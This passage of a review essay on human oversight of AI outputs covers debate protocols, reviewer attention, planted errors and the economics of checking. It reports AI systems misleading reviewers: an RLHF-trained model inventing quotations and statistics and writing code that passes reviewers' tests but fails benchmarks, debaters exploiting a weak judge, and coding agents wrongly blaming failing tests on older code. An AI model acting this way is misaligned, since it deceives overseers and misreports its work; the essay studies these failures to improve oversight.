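Debate did better than a single adviser in all three comparisons, but no better than letting people look at the evidence themselves in the other three. The single adviser is a deliberately harsh comparison because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time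 would do better than debate. Many current models would be right more often than that on ordinary questions. The case for debate is therefore strongest where a model is often wrong or has an incentive to mislead, and where the judge has no independent way to check.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate could fail even with a careful judge. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that, in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, a dishonest debater could win with an *obfuscated argument*. The debater splits the argument for a false conclusion into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, and neither side can find the error.

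*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, and splits this into 100 claims, each that the number has no factors in a certain range. The honest debater may know from a quick mathematical test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal a factor. If only one range contains a factor, the honest debater can only guess which one, with a 1 per cent chance of exposing the false claim. The judge sees the honest debater object to the argument without being able to say what is wrong with it.

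Barnes and Christiano had also seen debaters win by using ambiguous language and shifting its meaning later. They proposed *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to the later argument, so it cannot adjust its definitions to fit. Cross-examination addresses ambiguity, but it cannot reveal a flaw that the opponent never knew how to find. It is also hard to test with human debaters, because nobody can save a person's state of mind.

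Prover-estimator debate addresses obfuscated arguments more directly. The prover still splits the problem into smaller claims, but the other debater, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to identify the false one. In a simplified version of the example above, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a 99 per cent chance of being true. That implies one false claim on average, which is enough to reject a conclusion that requires every claim to be true. The prover would then have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it cannot do without knowing where the flaw is.

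The protocol has mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions about the argument and the debaters' abilities. In its research agenda, UK AISI notes that oversight methods of this kind need stability, meaning that small changes in the inputs should not greatly change the result, and that researchers may not be able to prove that the methods are stable. UK AISI describes prover-estimator debate as untested and asks for experiments with people. These would need to test whether judges can work with a long list of probabilities, most of them close to one.

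### When training rewards persuasion

Critics and debaters will have to help people judge models that have learned what people approve of. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing, suggests how hard that could be. The effect appeared both with a reward model built for the same reading task and with one trained on ordinary votes from Arena. With the Arena model, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. For wrong programs, the share accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent.

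The reviewers had not become careless. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of reviewers, depending on the task, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

Reviewers' written comments help explain the change. Before RLHF, the model's argument for a wrong answer was sometimes irrelevant or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence. To support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics. The reviewer wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

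The programs became harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on their own tests, and the model had learned to pass tests of that kind. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's program. Reviewers also usually looked for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer of those mistakes.

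Wen and colleagues tried to catch the misleading answers with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Similar probes had been almost perfect at detecting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but this one did little better than chance. A model rewarded for correct answers misled people far less often. That suggests the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself, but this kind of training isn't possible where nobody knows the correct answers.

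Debate might provide a better reward for training models. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing what its developers want. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Neither finding shows whether people would catch more wrong answers from a model trained this way.

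The evidence for CriticGPT has a similar gap. Most of its training examples contained bugs that contractors had inserted, and its other tests used errors that a rater had already noticed or that the critic had found. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A useful next experiment would be to give reviewers a critic, a set of quotations or a debate while they judge answers that a model like Wen and colleagues' produced before and after RLHF.

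### What the studies recorded

Michael and colleagues kept the fullest record of how judges reached their verdicts, with each judge's probabilities, questions and comments from every round and a feedback form the judge filled in after learning the right answer. The probabilities show that some judges stopped immediately after changing their minds. Rahman and colleagues also recorded judges' questions and asked for a written justification with the final verdict. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that the questions are probably a better guide to a judge's thinking than the justification.

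Wen and colleagues recorded the tests that reviewers wrote, the time they took and their explanations. Parrish and colleagues surveyed judges about their general strategies, but the answers cannot show how anyone decided a particular question. The CriticGPT study recorded which of the critic's comments contractors kept, deleted or changed, but not whether they deleted a comment because they had checked it or because it looked wrong.

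Carro and colleagues mainly measured verdicts and confidence before and after each debate. Jain and colleagues also relied on verdicts. They asked workers how confident they were but did not use the answers in their analysis, and comments on the AI's help were optional, so they can only guess that workers ignored the one-round debate. Recording how far workers scrolled could have shown whether they reached the second argument, and a few think-aloud sessions could have shown what they thought of it.

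## What the cases share, where they differ, and how oversight could be designed

Reviewers in the seven cases have from 19 seconds to most of an hour for each item, and few regularly learn when they were wrong.

| Reviewers | What they review | Time available | Main cues | Typical lapse | Feedback | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference raters | Two chatbot answers | Self-paced, about 350 words a pair | Length, tone, formatting, citations | Skipping the end of an answer | None reported | Moderate: 300 raters, but no answer key |
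| Users of web agents | A finished online task | About 5 minutes | A sensible process, visible evidence | Missing one guessed or misread detail | None reported | Weak on size of effects: 12 people per study |
| Programmers | Code from an agent | Self-paced, about 6 to 11 minutes | Passed tests, tidy code | Running a check that cannot reveal the defect | Failed tests, but little about silent defects | Moderate: 36 people, known defects |
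| Content moderators | Flagged posts | About 19 seconds | Highlighted words, slurs | Following the flag without the context | An accuracy target | Good on causes, weak on frequency: 16 interviews |
| Doctors | Scans, notes, messages | Varies widely | The software's marks and drafts | Missing what the software missed | Later diagnoses, often delayed | Strong on screening results, moderate on single decisions |
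| Examiners and fact-checkers | Exam answers, websites | Seconds to several minutes | The mark scheme, a site's owner | Speeding up too early (examiners) | Seeded items and senior review (examiners) | Detailed but small: 12 examiners, 10 fact-checkers |
| Judges with AI help | Answers, code, claims | 90 seconds to 50 minutes | Quotations, arguments, the AI's verdict | Accepting the helper's mistake | The right answer, in some experiments | Fairly strong, but results conflict |

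### Plausible outputs, weak checks and misplaced confidence

Reviewers often approved an output because it looked like good work. Users of web agents accepted wrong answers that came from a sensible search, and historians trusted a web page because it had references. Plausibility is weak evidence that a language model is right, and Wen and colleagues found that training a model on reviewers' approval makes that evidence even weaker.

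Most reviewers checked something, but often in a way that could not have exposed the error. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* reran an example that the faulty code handled correctly. Web-agent users confirmed the arithmetic but overlooked mistakes elsewhere. Doctors edited drafted messages but left the dangerous advice in. Judged by the number of checks or edits they made, all these reviewers would have seemed diligent.

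Reviewers' confidence was also usually a poor guide to their accuracy. Programmers who missed a silent defect were nearly as sure of the code as those who caught one. In the second web-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several people believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed relevant information. Judges who read debates were an exception, since their most confident verdicts were right more often than the rest. A manager who wants to use confidence to choose which approvals need a second look should first test whether it predicts accuracy on items with known answers.

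### Differences that affect the remedy

More time would probably do more for a moderator who has 19 seconds than for a programmer who stops after six minutes because the tests have passed. Expertise seemed to protect doctors better against the software's false marks than against its omissions. Incentives also differ, since a moderator may lose the job for working slowly, while a programmer whose colleagues depend on the code has a reason to read every line.

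Some review tasks also have no right answer. The raters studied by de Langis and colleagues agreed with the dataset's original labels 59 per cent of the time, and the researchers who built that dataset had agreed with their own raters only 63 per cent of the time. Some of these disagreements must be mistakes and others differences in taste, but the labels cannot show which are which. Designs that reward reviewers for catching errors are much better suited to code, scans and factual claims than to a choice between two styles of writing.

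### Stating requirements and assumptions

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a list of requirements and assumptions, which could help reviewers who would otherwise accept an answer because the process looked reasonable. With the list, people found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

The interviews suggest ways to improve oversight. Two people in the second study used the listed assumptions to find errors. Another valued seeing what the agent had failed to find, and said the other displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". The green ticks in the third study hid such uncertainty, because they looked the same whether or not the agent was right. A designer could leave each requirement unticked until the reviewer has opened the evidence, and then test whether reviewers read the evidence or just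 click through it.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, went further and made people think about a plan's assumptions. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think before continuing. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Depending on their group, people answered questions about what the plan assumed, considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both, or did neither.

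People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. The difference in overreliance was significant only between these two groups, so the experiment did not show that asking about assumptions works better than asking no questions.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to point the other way, linking the assumption questions to less than half the odds of an accurate review. But it also contradicts the raw averages by reversing the order of all four groups and making faulty drafts look easier to judge than sound ones. This may be because the researchers' model predicted mistakes instead of accurate reviews, in which case the result would favour the assumption questions.

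Ghosh and colleagues also held think-aloud sessions with 12 other people. Questions about the plan often led them to inspect steps they had skipped and return to the source material. That is useful, though its effect on accuracy is still uncertain.

### Asking for a test that could fail

A manager could ask reviewers to say, before they run a check, which result would make them reject the output. A reviewer who cannot name one is probably running a check that the output would pass whether or not it was right.

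*TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system written entirely by AI, gives a subtle example of such a check. If the same code writes and reads the data, a test shows only that the writing and reading are consistent with each other. Suppose a program swaps the day and month when it saves a date, and swaps them back when it loads the file. The test passes, and the error appears only when another program opens the file. To catch it, the reviewer has to compare the saved date with one from an independent source.

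Asking the agent for tests is not enough. *FeatureArc* (2026) studied coding agents that added features to programs in stages. The agents' checks covered every requirement in 68.4 per cent of stages, but a check can cover the right behaviour and still expect the wrong result. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agents said the failure was unrelated to their work or older than it. They had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. A reviewer can ask the agent to run the failing test on the starting code, which could prove the agent wrong.

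The main weakness of this design is that a reviewer has to imagine the right kind of failure. Nearly everyone missed the timetable defect in *Looks Fine to Me*, and someone who never thinks of back-to-back classes cannot write a test for them. Kaufman and Murali's programmers mostly looked for a failing example after they became suspicious, so telling reviewers to look for one first might still help. Researchers could give that instruction to half of a group of programmers and compare how many silent defects each half catches.

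### Committing to a judgment first

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may never form their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) recruited 199 people online to test several ways to prevent this. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to swap, and for what, to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

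Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three cognitive forcing designs, in which they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

| Help provided | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
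| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the harm from wrong suggestions and kept the overall benefit of the AI. But people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than waiting for it.

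People also tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them do better on wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. On the full task, only those people improved significantly when the AI was wrong, but both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient to remove.

de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried leaving out part of the AI's explanation so that people had to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, although performance varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people enjoyed thinking.

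This seems to conflict with Kaufman and Murali's finding that comments that left out a condition led programmers to worse judgements. The difference may be whether people notice the gap. Readers tend to fill in a missing step in a path, while a comment that omits a condition can look complete.

An AI can also let a person give their reasoning first and then respond to it. *AI help me think but for myself* compared this approach with ordinary recommendations in an investment task. Building on people's own reasons led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommendations took less effort and offered more new ideas.

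These benefits may not last. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested such methods within single sessions. After a few weeks, a reviewer might enter any first answer just to see the AI's. Committing to an answer first also takes time on every item, so it makes most sense where a mistake would have serious consequences.

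### Planted errors with feedback

Planted errors give reviewers feedback that they rarely get from real ones. Exam boards and airports already use them. Programmers caught more silent defects after getting feedback on their first round, though practice may also have helped.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest that when a reviewer misses a planted error, an employer could respond with a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. As at airports, reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors instead of real ones.

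Real errors are usually too rare to measure a reviewer's skill. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, illustrates the problem with automatic graders. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a random 100 will contain about two, and one miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 planted errors, a reviewer who catches half has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about

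50 ± 1.96 × √(50 × 50 / 40) ≈ 50 ± 15 per cent.

That would reveal a serious problem but would not be precise enough to rank colleagues who perform similarly.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested an AI reviewer of scientific code with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. Two of its checks would also suit tests of human reviewers. The researchers checked whether each rejection named the planted defect, and 44 of 46 did. They also examined the objections to clean changes and found that most pointed to real weaknesses. An employer who automatically counted every objection to a clean change as a false alarm would penalize reviewers for good work.

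Employers could keep the set of planted errors current by adding mistakes that customers or colleagues found after approval. They also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before releasing the output.

### Routing items by difficulty

Checking everything equally can waste attention. In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops did not record which approach caught more errors.

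Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment gives better evidence on accuracy. Sending people the sentences on which the AI had the lowest confidence raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. But under this approach, errors the AI makes with high confidence never reach a person, so reviewers should also get some randomly chosen items. Reviewers who see only difficult items may also tire sooner, as moderators may when software handles the easy posts.

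Employers can also direct reviewers' attention to particular parts of an item. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people using AI advice. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is limited. Citing sources had more reliable benefits because it made checking easier. Jarmak recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. For example, a program can confirm that a link works, which leaves the reviewer time to judge whether the page supports the claim.

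### Rotation and time limits

Mackworth's observers missed more signals after the first half-hour, which is a good reason to limit long periods of monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not test, compulsory breaks, shifts, and rotation between work with and without AI. Working without AI could also keep reviewers' skills in use.

Breaks would not solve every attention problem. People miss rare targets even when they are fresh, so a rested reviewer may still approve too readily if nearly all the outputs are sound. Rotation also adds work, because someone who takes over a long agent task has to learn what the agent has already done.

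Limiting the length of a session should not mean limiting the time for each item, because a per-item limit can push reviewers towards the moderators' shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that become shorter while approval rates stay the same. A fall in review time could mean fatigue or growing skill, and a manager could plant errors to help tell which.

### Paying for errors found

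Careful checking often takes time and brings the reviewer no reward. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports the conclusion that changing the effort and rewards involved could reduce mistakes. But money alone may not be enough. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for accuracy did not stop workers from relying too much on the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

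The payment also needs a penalty for false alarms. If a reviewer earns b for each real error and loses f for each false one, flagging an item pays when its chance of being faulty is greater than

f / (b + f).

If reviewers earn £4 for each faulty output they flag and lose £1 for each sound one, they gain on average by flagging anything with more than a 20 per cent chance of being faulty. Without the penalty, they would earn the most by flagging everything.

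Such payments are a poor substitute for wages when errors are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of outputs are faulty and a six-minute check catches 70 per cent of the faults. At £4 per fault caught, a reviewer would earn an average of 5.6 pence per output, or 56 pence an hour. The payments could still work as a bonus on top of a normal wage, especially if planted errors also count. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets and not asking people to review work they benefit from approving, which addresses the same problem without paying for each error.

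### Oversight as a job

Some errors are invisible to anyone who looks at one item at a time. A teacher could check exam marks one by one without noticing that an AI was adding two-thirds of a mark on average. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a system designer might watch for declining performance across many scans, and a compliance officer might order retraining after reports from patients. The organisation has to assign and train people for each role. The framework is a proposal, but it specifies who should look for which kind of failure.

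Overseers also need reasons to do the job well. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted clear responsibilities, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. Without these, oversight can become monotonous and use little of a specialist's knowledge.

Requiring people to approve an AI's output does not ensure that they check it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people spend about 15 minutes with an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature that required their approval at three points. Afterwards, 35 per cent chose 4 or 5 out of 5 when rating their trust in the AI's summaries without further human checking. People who expected to save more time tended to give higher ratings. The survey measured trust, so it can't show how many people approved something without reading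 it.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. A user has to follow the agent's plan, understand its actions and foresee their consequences, often while trying to finish a task of their own. The agent produces more than the user can read and keeps asking for permission, so the user starts to approve without paying attention. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes worse at recognising mistakes.

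They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans more readily. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will produce more such outputs, which discourage scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as the work proceeds. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time.

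The evidence for the feedback loop is stronger than the evidence for the loss of skill. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on approval made wrong answers more convincing. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures how well people catch an agent's mistakes. A stronger test would be to follow reviewers for months, have some regularly work without AI, and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

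### When checking is not worth the time

A reviewer who skips a check may also be making a sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets out when this is so. Suppose a share q of outputs is faulty, and finding a fault that is there takes κ minutes on average. In V minutes, the chance of finding it is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ).

A fault costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it escapes, so each catch saves c − R minutes. At the start, each minute of checking has a chance of about q/κ of finding a fault. Checking is therefore worth starting only if

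q > κ / (c − R).

Lijo gives an example in which κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85 per cent. If 2 per cent of outputs are faulty, checking at first saves an average of 2.36 minutes for each minute spent. The rate of saving then falls, because the reviewer is more and more likely to have found any fault already. The best time to stop is after

κ × ln(q(c − R) / κ) = 5 × ln 2.36 ≈ 4.3 minutes,

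by which point the reviewer will have caught about 58 per cent of the faults. Letting the rest through is cheaper than looking for them.

The argument depends on reviewers knowing the error rate. A reviewer who thought that only 0.2 per cent of outputs were faulty would not check at all, and would lose an average of 2.5 minutes per output to the faults that got through. To be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent, a company would need to check 352 outputs in a row carefully and find no faults.

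Lijo tested the effect of a false belief about the error rate on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of documents when told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, and in none when told the true rate.

The choice to check also depends on who suffers from mistakes. If checking takes a moderator's time but a mistake would harm someone else, skipping the check can be rational for the moderator and still be a bad policy.

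Lijo's model and Mitchell and colleagues' argument can both be right. If reviewers lose skill, they will take longer to find a fault. Doubling κ to 10 minutes would reduce the best checking time from 4.3 minutes to 1.7 and the catch rate from 58 to 15 per cent. Less skilled reviewers would then have good reason to check less, and so would get even less practice.

### A thousand outputs and ten hours

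Checking 1,000 outputs for 4.3 minutes each would take about 72 hours. Suppose 20 of the outputs are faulty and the company has only ten hours for review. Its reviewers could spend 36 seconds on every output or six minutes on each of 100 of them.

The better choice depends on how hard the faults are to find. For easy and moderate faults, the catch rates below come from Lijo's formula with κ at 1 and 5 minutes. For hidden faults, the assumed rates are 2 and 70 per cent, because a reviewer may need several minutes to set up a test before having much chance of finding anything. The last column assumes the company can pick out a suspicious tenth containing 8 of the 20 faults.

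| Type of fault | Caught in 36 seconds | Caught in 6 minutes | Found by a brief look at everything | Found in a random tenth | Found in a suspicious tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45% | Nearly 100% | 9.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Moderate | 11% | 70% | 2.3 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Hidden | 2% | 70% | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

A brief look at everything finds the most easy faults. For moderate ones, careful review wins only if the company has some way to pick suspicious outputs. For hidden faults, even a random tenth is better than a brief look at everything. In general, careful review of a selected tenth finds more when

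share of all faults in the selected tenth > brief catch rate / careful catch rate.

The selected tenth must therefore contain more than 45 per cent of the easy faults, 16 per cent of the moderate ones or 3 per cent of the hidden ones. Even the best result in the table leaves 11 of the 20 faults undiscovered.

Selection can also find fewer faults than random sampling. If the AI is most confident about its faulty outputs, the tenth it marks as doubtful might contain only one fault, and careful reviewers would find 0.7 faults on average. The company could guard against this by using one of its ten hours to check ten random outputs. It would learn little from one batch, but after 35 batches reviewers would have checked 350 random outputs containing about seven faults, and could see whether the selection tends to miss a particular kind of fault.

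The company can also measure the catch rates instead of assuming them. It could plant 40 known faults among outputs that reviewers read briefly and 40 among those they read carefully, then compare how many they catch in each group.
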